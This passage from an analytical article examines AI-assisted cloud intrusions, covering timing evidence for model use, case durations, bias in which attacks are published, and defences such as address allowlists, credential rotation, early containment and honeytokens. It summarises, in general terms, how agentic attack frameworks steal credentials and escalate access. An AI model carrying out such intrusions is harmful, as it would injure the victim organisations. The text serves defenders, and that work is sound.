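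Baciu infers from the timing of the commands that a person chose the tasks and a model dealt with the errors. On 13 September the attacker ran a command, ran it again unchanged 41 seconds later, changed one part of it 49 seconds after that, and rewrote it for a different Windows tool after another 47 seconds. A person would normally need longer for a complete rewrite than for a small change. Over nine retries, the wait was always between 40 and 101 seconds, however much the attacker changed. The attacker took minutes to begin new tasks.

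A model of some kind probably wrote the corrections, but the attacker may have used a chatbot rather than an agent, which would still make the attack AI-assisted. The timing fits this explanation at least as well. Forty seconds or more is slow compared with the agents on AWS's decoy server and in JADEPUFFER, but about right for a person who pastes an error message into a chatbot and copies back the answer. Baciu acknowledges that Bitdefender could not rule out a person working this way, because it had no access to the attacker's machine.

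Like Sygnia, Bitdefender had to work from traces of the intrusion, and its conclusion is no more certain than Sygnia's. But Bitdefender published the number of seconds between commands, so outsiders can test its reasoning.

### What the durations measure

The table sets these cases beside Sygnia's and the eight-minute case from November 2025.

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Duration | Evidence for AI | Human role |
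|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig's eight-minute case | First use of leaked keys | Start of the code change that gave administrator rights | 8 minutes | Comments in the code, invented account numbers and repository | Unclear |
| Sygnia's case | First access | Broad control of the cloud, in most accounts | About 72 hours | Fast tailored scripts, formatted reports, parallel use of keys | One attacker, who handed over an unknown share of the work |
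| Google's mass theft of logins | Planning of the campaign | Thousands of credentials collected | Under 6 hours | The prompt and the agents' instructions | Wrote the prompt, then left the agents to work |
| Unit 42's case | Break-in through a public interface | Takeover of the victim's AI services | Under 10 hours | Calls to several models, agents' files, the attacker's statement | Set objectives and made the main decisions |
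| ARTEX campaign in @IT's summary | First compromised account | Deep access to systems | Usually about 4 hours, at least 15 minutes | Known framework and its traces in the logs | Set the goal |
| CyberStrikeAI (Elastic) | First alert | Last activity from the server | 16 days | Control panel on the attacking server, speed | Unclear |
| 3AM (Baciu) | One attempt at a command | The next attempt | 40 to 101 seconds | Steady pace of retries, errors in commands | Chose the tasks, and perhaps copied the model's answers |

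The six-hour campaign came before both the Sygnia and Unit 42 reports, and the eight-minute case was older still. The difference between Sygnia's 72 hours and Unit 42's ten therefore doesn't show that attackers became seven times faster between the two reports.

Sysdig's eight minutes cover a single step. If Sysdig had timed the intrusion to its end, as Unit 42 did, the figure would be one hour and 51 minutes. Google's six hours include planning and building, but probably not the first break-in. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* includes the break-in at first, then counts only from the planning. The six hours also measure the time taken to collect logins from thousands of strangers, rather than to take control of one company. The attacker was active on at most four of the 16 days.

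Some of these intrusions lasted only until defenders stopped them, so the same agent's attack would have lasted longer against a slower victim. Sysdig's intruder eventually lost access, and Barracuda's intruder had 44 hours because the company took that long to notice. It is not known whether anyone stopped Sygnia's intruder or whether the attacker had enough control by then to make demands.

The victims' defences also affect how fast an intrusion moves. An agent that finds an administrator password in the first file it opens will be faster than a better agent in a well-kept network. A fair comparison would cover many victims and time the same events in each intrusion, such as the first new credential, the first administrator rights and the first stolen data. The public accounts of Sygnia's case don't give times for any of these events.

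### Which attacks become public

Even a table with consistently measured times would be misleading, because investigators see only some attacks and publish only some of those. On 5 November the internet-scanning company Censys counted 1,465 machines with an exposed ARTEX control panel, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. About 650 of them looked like copies of the same set-up, which leaves roughly 815 separate ones. Some must belong to legitimate testers, but Wiz could connect only nine published incidents to the October wave and counted twenty more in the next three weeks.

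Some victims could not find anyone to investigate. Guy Segal, Sygnia's chief executive, told Reuters that the firm turned away as many companies on 29 October as it had between January and June (*Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, The Business Times). Sygnia will not be able to publish case studies of the incidents it turned away.

Careless attackers are also easier to study than careful ones. Google and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both observe that the current frameworks give up stealth for speed, which helps defenders notice them. Check Point could read the operators' instructions only because the operators had left their databases open. Talos, the research group of the technology company Cisco, also studies logs of prompts that attackers left behind by mistake. An attacker who used a model privately to write a few good scripts, and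 then worked slowly, might never appear in a report about AI.

Among the attacks that investigators do see, the fast ones make better news stories. The typical ARTEX intrusion reported by Google took about four hours and the fastest took 15 minutes, but @IT put the 15 minutes in its headline. David Kennedy, a former NSA hacker, told CNN that AI agents had stolen a client's data and encrypted its files in 14 minutes. IBTimes UK's *Living on Borrowed Time* points out that the client remains anonymous and nobody has independently verified the account.

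Failed attacks get less attention than successful ones. Reports usually describe VAPOR PANDA's campaign by its 200 targets, though CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside fewer than one in twenty of them. The real number of break-ins may be higher, and The Vanguard USA puts it at about 140. The cryptocurrency campaign that earned nothing would probably have stayed unknown if Check Point had not found the database, because no victim had lost money to report.

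The published cases therefore probably make the typical AI attack look faster and more successful than it is, and AI attacks in general look rarer. Reuters avoided part of this problem by asking 16 companies about all their incidents in October, not just the striking ones. Most reported large increases, many of them between 30% and 100%, and Sygnia said attacks had tripled since the previous October. But the companies counted attacks of every kind, so the figures don't show how much of the increase was due to agents.

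## How defenders can respond to faster intrusions

Sygnia recommended seven containment measures, which Infosecurity Magazine lists. Most limit where people and programs can connect from and what they can reach. These limits can save a team a lot of time because they block an intruder's route even when the team doesn't know which credentials the intruder holds.

### Closing the intruder's routes

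The first measure, and probably the most useful on the list, is to accept cloud management requests only from trusted IP addresses, such as those of the company's offices. This rule would have made the stolen key useless on the attacker's computer. It would have interrupted the search for secrets, the creation of new users and the disruption of services, because all three depended on requests to AWS. But the company has to include every legitimate source, such as an outside CI/CD service, or its software releases will stop.

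The rule also does not stop an intruder who works from one of the company's own servers. This intruder had opened reverse shells on several machines. Sygnia's advice to restrict outbound traffic addresses this, because a server that can contact only a payment provider and a software supplier, for example, cannot connect to the attacker's machine. The restriction would also have made it harder to send database copies out through those servers, but not to copy data through AWS's own interface.

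Sygnia also advises blocking known malicious addresses and closing off systems that the company has exposed by accident. Blocking malicious addresses is weaker than allowing only approved ones, because the team has to identify each malicious address first. This intruder used four keys from a single address, so blocking it would have worked until the intruder switched to another.

Defenders can also switch off the remote-access VPN, which lets employees at home into the company's network, until the intrusion is contained. Someone with a stolen VPN login would appear to be inside the network and could pass the address check. No account mentions this intruder using a VPN, so switching it off would have been a precaution against a possible way back in. Doing so also locks out employees who work from home, and these may include the people handling the incident.

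Limiting GitHub and Bitbucket access to approved IP addresses would have made it harder for the intruder to move from AWS into the company's code, because a stolen token would not have worked from the attacker's own computer. These limits do not stop someone who already controls an approved machine. Unit 42 therefore recommends that several people review every change to the files that define cloud servers and permissions. This might have stopped the intruder from altering deployment files, if the company stored them in its repositories.

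Network segmentation divides a network so that each machine can reach only the systems it needs. An intruder with a shell on a web server could then query that server's database but not the others, which would have limited the data theft.

The last measure is to route web traffic through a web application firewall, which rejects requests that resemble known attacks. It is the only one of the seven measures aimed mainly at the first step, the weakness in the internet-facing application. Whether it would have worked depends on what that weakness was. The firewall would not have helped once the intruder had the key, because requests made with the key went to Amazon rather than to the company's application.

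### New credentials and clean servers

According to Elektrine, Sygnia also advises victims to rotate credentials aggressively and warns that they may have to rebuild a broadly compromised environment. Rotating credentials, which means issuing new ones and disabling the old ones, would have broken the cycle in which each stolen credential led to more.

Defenders have to remove the intruder's access to stored passwords before changing those passwords. If they save a new database password in Secrets Manager while the intruder still controls an identity that can read it, the intruder will have the new password within minutes. Temporary credentials can keep working after defenders disable the key used to obtain them, so defenders also have to revoke those sessions or wait for them to expire.

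To rebuild, the company deletes its servers and containers and creates them again from templates, files that describe what each one should contain. This removes reverse shells and planted programs without anyone having to find them. Because this intruder had tampered with deployment files, the company would need trusted copies from before the intrusion, and it may not know exactly when that began. The company has to remove the extra IAM users separately.

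### Containment before the investigation is complete

Incident responders have often preferred to find out how far an intruder has got before they remove anything. An intruder who sees one key stop working may destroy evidence or switch to another way in, so the team maps all the routes, then closes them together. This makes sense against a spy who has been inside for months, but it works badly against someone who gains new access every hour, because the map is out of date before the team finishes it.

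According to Callahan, Sygnia recommends a "momentum-based" response, in which defenders use broad, automated containment before they fully understand the attack. A team that sees suspicious use of one key might restrict management access, freeze software releases and cut outbound traffic within the first hour. It would then investigate with those blocks in place and lift them one by one as it cleared each system.

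Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intruder gains six credentials an hour and the team revokes four. After 12 hours, the intruder has 24 working credentials, even though the team has revoked 48. If the team instead starts 12 hours after the break-in, the intruder already has 72. Even if the team then revokes eight an hour, it will need another 36 hours to revoke them all, because the intruder is still gaining six an hour.

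If the intruder sends every request from outside, blocking all unfamiliar addresses stops all the stolen credentials from working at once, including those the team hasn't found. But the credentials will still work if the intruder has already moved inside, for example to a shell on a company server. The team should therefore cut outbound traffic at the same time as it blocks the addresses, then look for requests from its own servers that it can't explain.

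Mandiant recommends credentials that expire quickly, according to @IT. If each credential in the example lasted an hour, the intruder would never have more than about six working ones, even if the team revoked none. (An intruder who controls a server that keeps receiving fresh credentials can get round this.)

Unit 42 proposes more synchronised containment, with automated procedures that would revoke credentials, end login sessions, freeze pipelines and isolate cloud accounts at the same time. It had investigated an intruder who had ways to return in five kinds of places and might have been able to use any one of them to restore the others. Most of Unit 42's steps concern identities, unlike Sygnia's seven measures, which mostly concern networks.

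Early containment also has drawbacks. It alerts the intruder, and deleting a server destroys whatever was in its memory, possibly including the intruder's scripts. Isolating the server preserves more evidence. In the case Sygnia reported, secrecy would have helped little once the intruder began shutting down services to get the company's attention.

### What defenders can detect

Fast intrusions leave several kinds of traces, but ordinary work can produce all of them.

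| Signal | Innocent cause | What helps to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Many identities at one address | Colleagues share an office connection | Whether these identities usually appear together |
| A burst of requests | A backup or a software release | Whether it fits the schedule and the program's usual tasks |
| Mass listing of users, buckets or secrets | A security scan or a cost audit | Whether this identity normally does such work |
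| Repeated refusals, then a success | A program with an expired password that someone corrects | Whether the requests changed between attempts |
| Sudden use of AI models | A developer trying out a new product | Whether anyone can confirm the project |

Microsoft considers bursts of activity at machine speed the surest sign of ARTEX, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”*. When one of its agents succeeds, the framework immediately sends more to start the next stage. IP addresses and user agents are less reliable signs because Microsoft has seen attackers change both to get past simple filters, Help Net Security reports. A rule that counts identities per address would have caught the intruder Sygnia described but would miss an attacker who keeps changing addresses. A second rule that flags any identity appearing at many addresses would catch some of those attackers.

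Counting requests can also miss the misuse of a key. Datadog describes a user whose key was used for between about 1,500 and 7,300 requests a day for two months. On the last day, someone used the key to explore Amazon's notification service in four regions at once. The daily total would not have revealed this, but the activity stood out because the user had never made that kind of request before. ARTEX's 27-event permission check in AWS would add less than 2% to the number of requests on this user's quietest day.

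Investigators can also link events that look minor on their own. In an example from AWS, a web developer's role fails to create a user called "adm1n", then runs an AI model without authorisation about an hour and a half later. The shared role and internet address connect the two events.

ExtraHop, which sells network monitoring, makes a similar point about Sygnia's case in *Two Cloud Breaches Show How AI Is Compressing the Attack Timeline* (2026). The article argues that the best time to catch the intruder was while they were moving between systems, because after the impact actions only recovery and negotiation remained. This slightly overstates the problem, since containment could still have prevented further disruption. The article also recommends watching network traffic, where it says even an intruder with valid credentials leaves a trace. But a request from the attacker's computer to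 AWS never crosses the victim's network, so a company needs cloud logs as well.

Decoys cause fewer false alarms. A honeytoken, for example, is a fake credential left where no legitimate user would look, so almost any use of it is suspicious. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends them in an eight-point plan summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, partly because they use up an agent's time and limited attempts. According to @IT, Microsoft found that decoys reduced attack traffic and gave precise alerts. One type of decoy plants false evidence of success so that the agent stops. The intruder in Sygnia's report searched widely for secrets and would have had a good chance of picking up a fake key.

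Google expects attackers to become stealthier, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An agent that waits a few minutes between requests would no longer produce bursts, but it would still have to look for credentials, so honeytokens should remain useful for longer than rules based on speed.

### How quickly companies notice

Callahan contrasts fast attacks with an average of 219 days to detect a cloud breach. The article attributes this figure to Unit 42 without naming a report, so readers can't rely on it. The article also says that companies detect only 9% of cloud breaches within an hour. ITPro's *Cloud breaches are surging, but enterprises aren’t quick enough to react* gives the same figure from the security firm Check Point. ITPro adds that companies fixed 6% of incidents within the first hour and 62% of companies took more than a day to recover fully.

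Check Point's *Dangerous Blind Spots Costing Enterprises Time, Trust, and Agility* (2025) is based on a survey of more than 900 security and IT leaders. Its percentages depend on what those leaders knew and remembered, so they exclude breaches that nobody had noticed. Check Point published the findings in June 2025, before most of the agentic attacks described above.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which uses data from actual investigations, gives a median of 14 days between an intruder's entry and discovery in 2025, up from 11. Mandiant attributes the rise to a subset of intruders who stayed hidden for longer, often in network devices that companies don't monitor. Criminals who wanted a quick result were meanwhile getting faster, so a single median doesn't describe either group well.

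Fourteen days is more than four times as long as the intrusion Sygnia reported. A typical company would not necessarily have taken two weeks to discover that intrusion, because an extortionist eventually contacts the victim. It is more useful to know whether the company would notice before then, but we can't tell from Check Point's figures or Mandiant's median.

### What a false alarm costs

A company that wants to respond within minutes has to let software take some steps without waiting for a person. Those steps can do considerable harm when the software is wrong.

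Suppose an online shop sells $20,000 worth of goods an hour, and its automated containment misclassifies a software release as an attack and takes the checkout offline for two hours. The shop loses $40,000 in sales, or $480,000 a year if this happens every month. If a serious intrusion would cost $5 million and has a 5% chance of happening in a given year, the expected loss from intrusions is $250,000 a year. On these invented numbers, the shop would lose money on the automation even if it prevented every intrusion.

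A milder automatic response could block new users, new access keys and software releases without interrupting the checkout. If each false alarm cost $1,000 in delayed work, false alarms would cost $12,000 a year, and the automation would pay for itself by preventing a twentieth of the expected loss. In Sygnia's case, this response would have blocked the new users and keys and slowed the spread through the pipelines. It would not have stopped the intruder from reading secrets with credentials already stolen, so a person would still have had to decide quickly whether to take harsher steps.

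Automatic shutdowns also give extortionists a new way to take the checkout offline. An intruder could set off the alarm on purpose, and the company's own software would then shut down the checkout.

Defensive software can also fail. In November 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published a briefing based on an emergency session with more than 800 security chiefs, investigators and researchers. According to Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, the briefing warns that the volume of an agentic attack can slow or break logging and automated response tools. Fastly sells protection against heavy traffic, but its advice to test these tools under load is sensible whoever supplies them. Fastly also suggests giving every temporary block an owner and a review date, because a rule added in a hurry may otherwise still be causing problems months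 later.

### Who can take a system offline

Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) argues that better detection will not be enough. It quotes Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, who points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour.

A survey by Sygnia suggests that many companies have this problem. The title of Sygnia's report, *73% of CISOs Unprepared for the Next Big Cyber Attack* (2026), exaggerates the result for chief information security officers (CISOs). According to the text, 73% of more than 600 senior decision-makers think their organisation would "not be fully ready to execute under pressure" if a significant attack came tomorrow. Even someone who thought their company was nearly ready could have given that answer. Cyber Daily's *Majority of CISOs not ready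 for the next big cyber attack* (2026) reported the survey on 13 April, so it was not a reaction to the July case.

Of the organisations surveyed, 99% had a formal response plan. But 90% of respondents expected trouble coordinating the people involved, 89% cited limited involvement by executives or the board, and 75% said legal and communications staff slowed decisions down. Sygnia sells help with these problems, so it benefits from a worrying result. Still, the answers fit the July case, in which the victim had no prepared containment procedures.

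TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make* recommends deciding in advance who can order containment, pay a ransom or notify regulators, and rehearsing those decisions with executives. For the shop, this might mean that the engineer on duty can block unfamiliar addresses and freeze releases without asking anyone, but needs a named manager's approval to stop the checkout. If that manager doesn't answer within ten minutes, the engineer can go ahead. Writing these rules down takes very little effort and could save more time than a faster alert.

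Software could make such decisions sooner, but Sygnia is cautious about automating them. Its survey found that organisations with moderate or extensive AI use were more likely to rate parts of their incident response as effective. Sygnia takes this to mean that AI helps when it supports human judgement rather than replaces it. The survey can't show that AI caused the difference, because companies with bigger security budgets probably buy more AI and also have better plans.

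### Basic security or automation

Avi Dayan of Sygnia sees no tactical difference between a model's commands and a person's, but argues that the speed of AI-assisted intrusions changes how a security team has to operate. According to *One Hacker, 72 Hours, and an Extorted AWS Environment*, Dayan wants security teams to detect and fix intrusions much faster.

Two experts who commented on the JADEPUFFER attack in TechTarget put more weight on basic security. Consultant John Bambenek said AI was only exposing technology that had "always been waiting to be owned", meaning taken over. Chester Wisniewski of Sophos said AI had a big impact on the speed and scale of attacks but did not fundamentally change what attackers do. He called such attacks "noisy, but fast" and said companies need people who can react at any hour, since monitoring alone is not enough.

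On speed, Wisniewski is much closer to Dayan than to Bambenek. All three accept that the attackers relied on old weaknesses, and they disagree mostly about what a company should do first. Sygnia's guidance also includes basic security measures such as tighter permissions and better management of secrets. Unit 42 reached a similar view after testing its own attack agents, which exploited existing misconfigurations faster but did not necessarily create new kinds of openings.

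The NCSC advises companies to put basic controls first because AI-based defence programmes need time to mature, though it expects such defence to become the best answer eventually. The American agency CISA, which by November had responded to numerous incidents involving agentic frameworks, advises companies to limit what they expose to the internet, patch promptly, restrict permissions, segment networks and use phishing-resistant logins. Such logins would probably have done little in Sygnia's case, because a program using an access key normally needs no second factor.

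Roth goes further and proposes "defensive minimalism", in which organisations keep a long-lived credential, plugin or supplier connection only if they can justify it. Roth argues that obscure systems are no longer safe, because skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while agents make it practical to examine a small company's forgotten websites and old code.

Others give automation a higher priority. Google Cloud says organisations should automate more of their defences because attackers now exploit newly published flaws within days instead of weeks. In response to Sygnia's case, ThaiCERT also recommended automated response, alongside stricter access control. *AI-accelerated attacks demand mitigation now, patching later* (Stevens, 2026) quotes Daniel Shechter, whose company Miggo sells such tools and works with AWS. Shechter argues that a company that can't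 patch a flaw within an hour should block attacks on it first and patch later. In Sygnia's case, this could have helped only with the weakness in the victim's application.

In the earlier example, the intruder gained six credentials an hour and the team revoked four. Automation might raise the team's rate to seven. Removing half of the company's scattered secrets beforehand might instead cut the intruder's rate to three. Either change would shrink the backlog by one credential an hour.

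Unlike faster revocation, removing secrets works before anyone has noticed the intruder, hampers slow, quiet attackers as well as fast ones, and can't take the checkout offline because of a false alarm. But a large company may need months to find its old keys and narrow its permissions, and an attacker may arrive before it has finished. In the meantime, the company can prepare and test a rule that blocks unfamiliar addresses, and decide who is allowed to switch it on.
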